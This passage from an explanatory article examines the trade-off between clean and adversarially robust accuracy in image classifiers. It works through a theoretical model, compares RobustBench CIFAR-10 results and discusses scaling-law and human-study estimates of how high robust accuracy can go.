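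2. On clean data, the strong feature is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the weak features then disagree with it. The clean error rate is therefore (1 − p)q + pr.
3. After the attack, the weak features always point to the wrong label. The predictor is right if it follows a correct strong feature or goes against a wrong one, which gives an accuracy of pq + (1 − p)r.
4. Since p is at least 1/2, this accuracy is at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error rate.

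At p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a predictor with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. More data would not raise this limit, because the theorem holds even for a learner that knows the distribution. On 10,000 examples, the best clean predictor, which uses both kinds of feature, makes about 5 clean errors, while the best robust predictor makes about 500 robust errors.

In the same model, changing the norm can reverse a ranking. If the adversary may instead move the input by a straight-line distance of 1.1, it can now flip the strong feature, so the robust accuracy of the predictor that relies on that feature drops to 0%. The averaging predictor keeps about 97%, because inputs typically lie a distance of 3 from its boundary. The public leaderboards are poor evidence of how often this happens in practice, because the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 tables mostly contain models trained for their own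 norm.

### Do data, size or better training remove the trade-off?

The theorem shows that clean and robust accuracy can conflict, but not that they do for photographs. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that their model implicitly assumes that no predictor is both robust and very accurate. Their experiments found a similar pattern. With few training examples, adversarial training could raise clean accuracy, especially on handwritten digits, but with more examples it gave lower clean accuracy than standard training.

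Since then, larger networks and more data have improved both measures together. These models are all from the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the synthetic images are extra training data from image generators:

| Network | Synthetic images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, 2018 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 2021 | 1 million | 87.33% | 60.73% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 2023 | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% |
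| WideResNet-70-16, 2023 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-94-16, 2024 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Training methods and the quality of the synthetic images also changed between rows, so the table does not isolate the effect of data or size. It does show that poor training caused part of the loss in clean accuracy in 2018.

Robust models still lose some clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from the leaderboard with standard ones. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust models averaged 7.6 points less clean accuracy than standard models of the same or a similar architecture. The gap was 3.5 points for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 8.5 for ImageNet and 17.5 for CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the average robust model trailed the best standard model by about 25 points in 2019 and 14 in 2024.

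The largest gain favoured robustness in only two of the matched comparisons, by 0.4 points in each. One comparison used similar rather than identical architectures, and the other used a standard model trained with an older recipe, so neither is strong evidence that the trade-off has disappeared.

Enlarging a model without adding data can widen the gap between clean and certified accuracy. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters, its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 81.5% to 85.0%, but its certified accuracy at 108/255 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. Adding synthetic images raised the larger network's clean accuracy to 88.2% and its certified accuracy to 54.9%.

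The kind of training data also matters. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses a simple model in which hard examples carry a signal weaker than the permitted perturbation. Training on more hard examples raises clean accuracy on hard test examples but lowers robust accuracy on them, because the adversary can reverse the signal.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, prove that for binary classifiers flexible enough to take any shape, training for robustness at a small radius ε moves the decision boundary by at most order √ε from that of the best clean classifier, or order ε if the best boundary is regular enough. The bound is on distance, so a small shift can still add many errors when much of the data lies near the boundary. This is the case in the model of Tsipras and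 colleagues, where changing each weak feature by about 0.03 is typically enough to cross the averaging predictor's boundary.

*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) considers learning from a limited sample. It identifies a range of perturbation radii at which no learner can reduce both clean and robust error at their fastest possible rates across a family of distributions. Both errors can still fall with more data.

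### What a score leaves out

Regret subtracts the errors of the best comparator, but robust accuracy does not. In the earlier examples, one learner always plays the threshold 0.21 when 0.20 and 0.90 alternate, and another always plays 0.4 when a coin flip determines whether 0.47 or 0.52 comes next. Both have a robust accuracy of about 50%. The first could have scored 100% with another threshold, but no predictor could have done noticeably better than the second.

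The best CIFAR-10 model's 73.71% robust accuracy is just as ambiguous, because we can't tell from the score alone how many of its 2,629 robust errors a better model would have avoided.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, which produced that model, also estimates the highest attainable robust accuracy. It fits a curve to results from networks of different sizes, trained on datasets of different sizes and quality, and the curve levels off near 90%. Even with unlimited data, getting close to that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 modern AI chips. In the small human study mentioned earlier, people also scored about 90% on attacked images, because roughly a tenth of those images no longer fitted their original labels.

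If 90% is the right ceiling, about 1,000 of the 2,629 errors are unavoidable and the other 1,600 or so could be avoided. But neither estimate proves a limit. The curve describes one family of training methods, and accuracy could level off elsewhere with a different method. A predictor could also exceed the human figure by keeping the original label on images that people would label differently.

A model that matched people's score might still classify images differently from people. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet models confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On the images designed to set it against another model, each model matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice at least 85% of the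 time. The images were chosen to expose these particular models, but 17 other robust models also agreed with people only 67.3% to 81.3% of the time, less often than people agreed with each other. Robust accuracy could not have revealed this, because it is measured only in small neighbourhoods of the test images.
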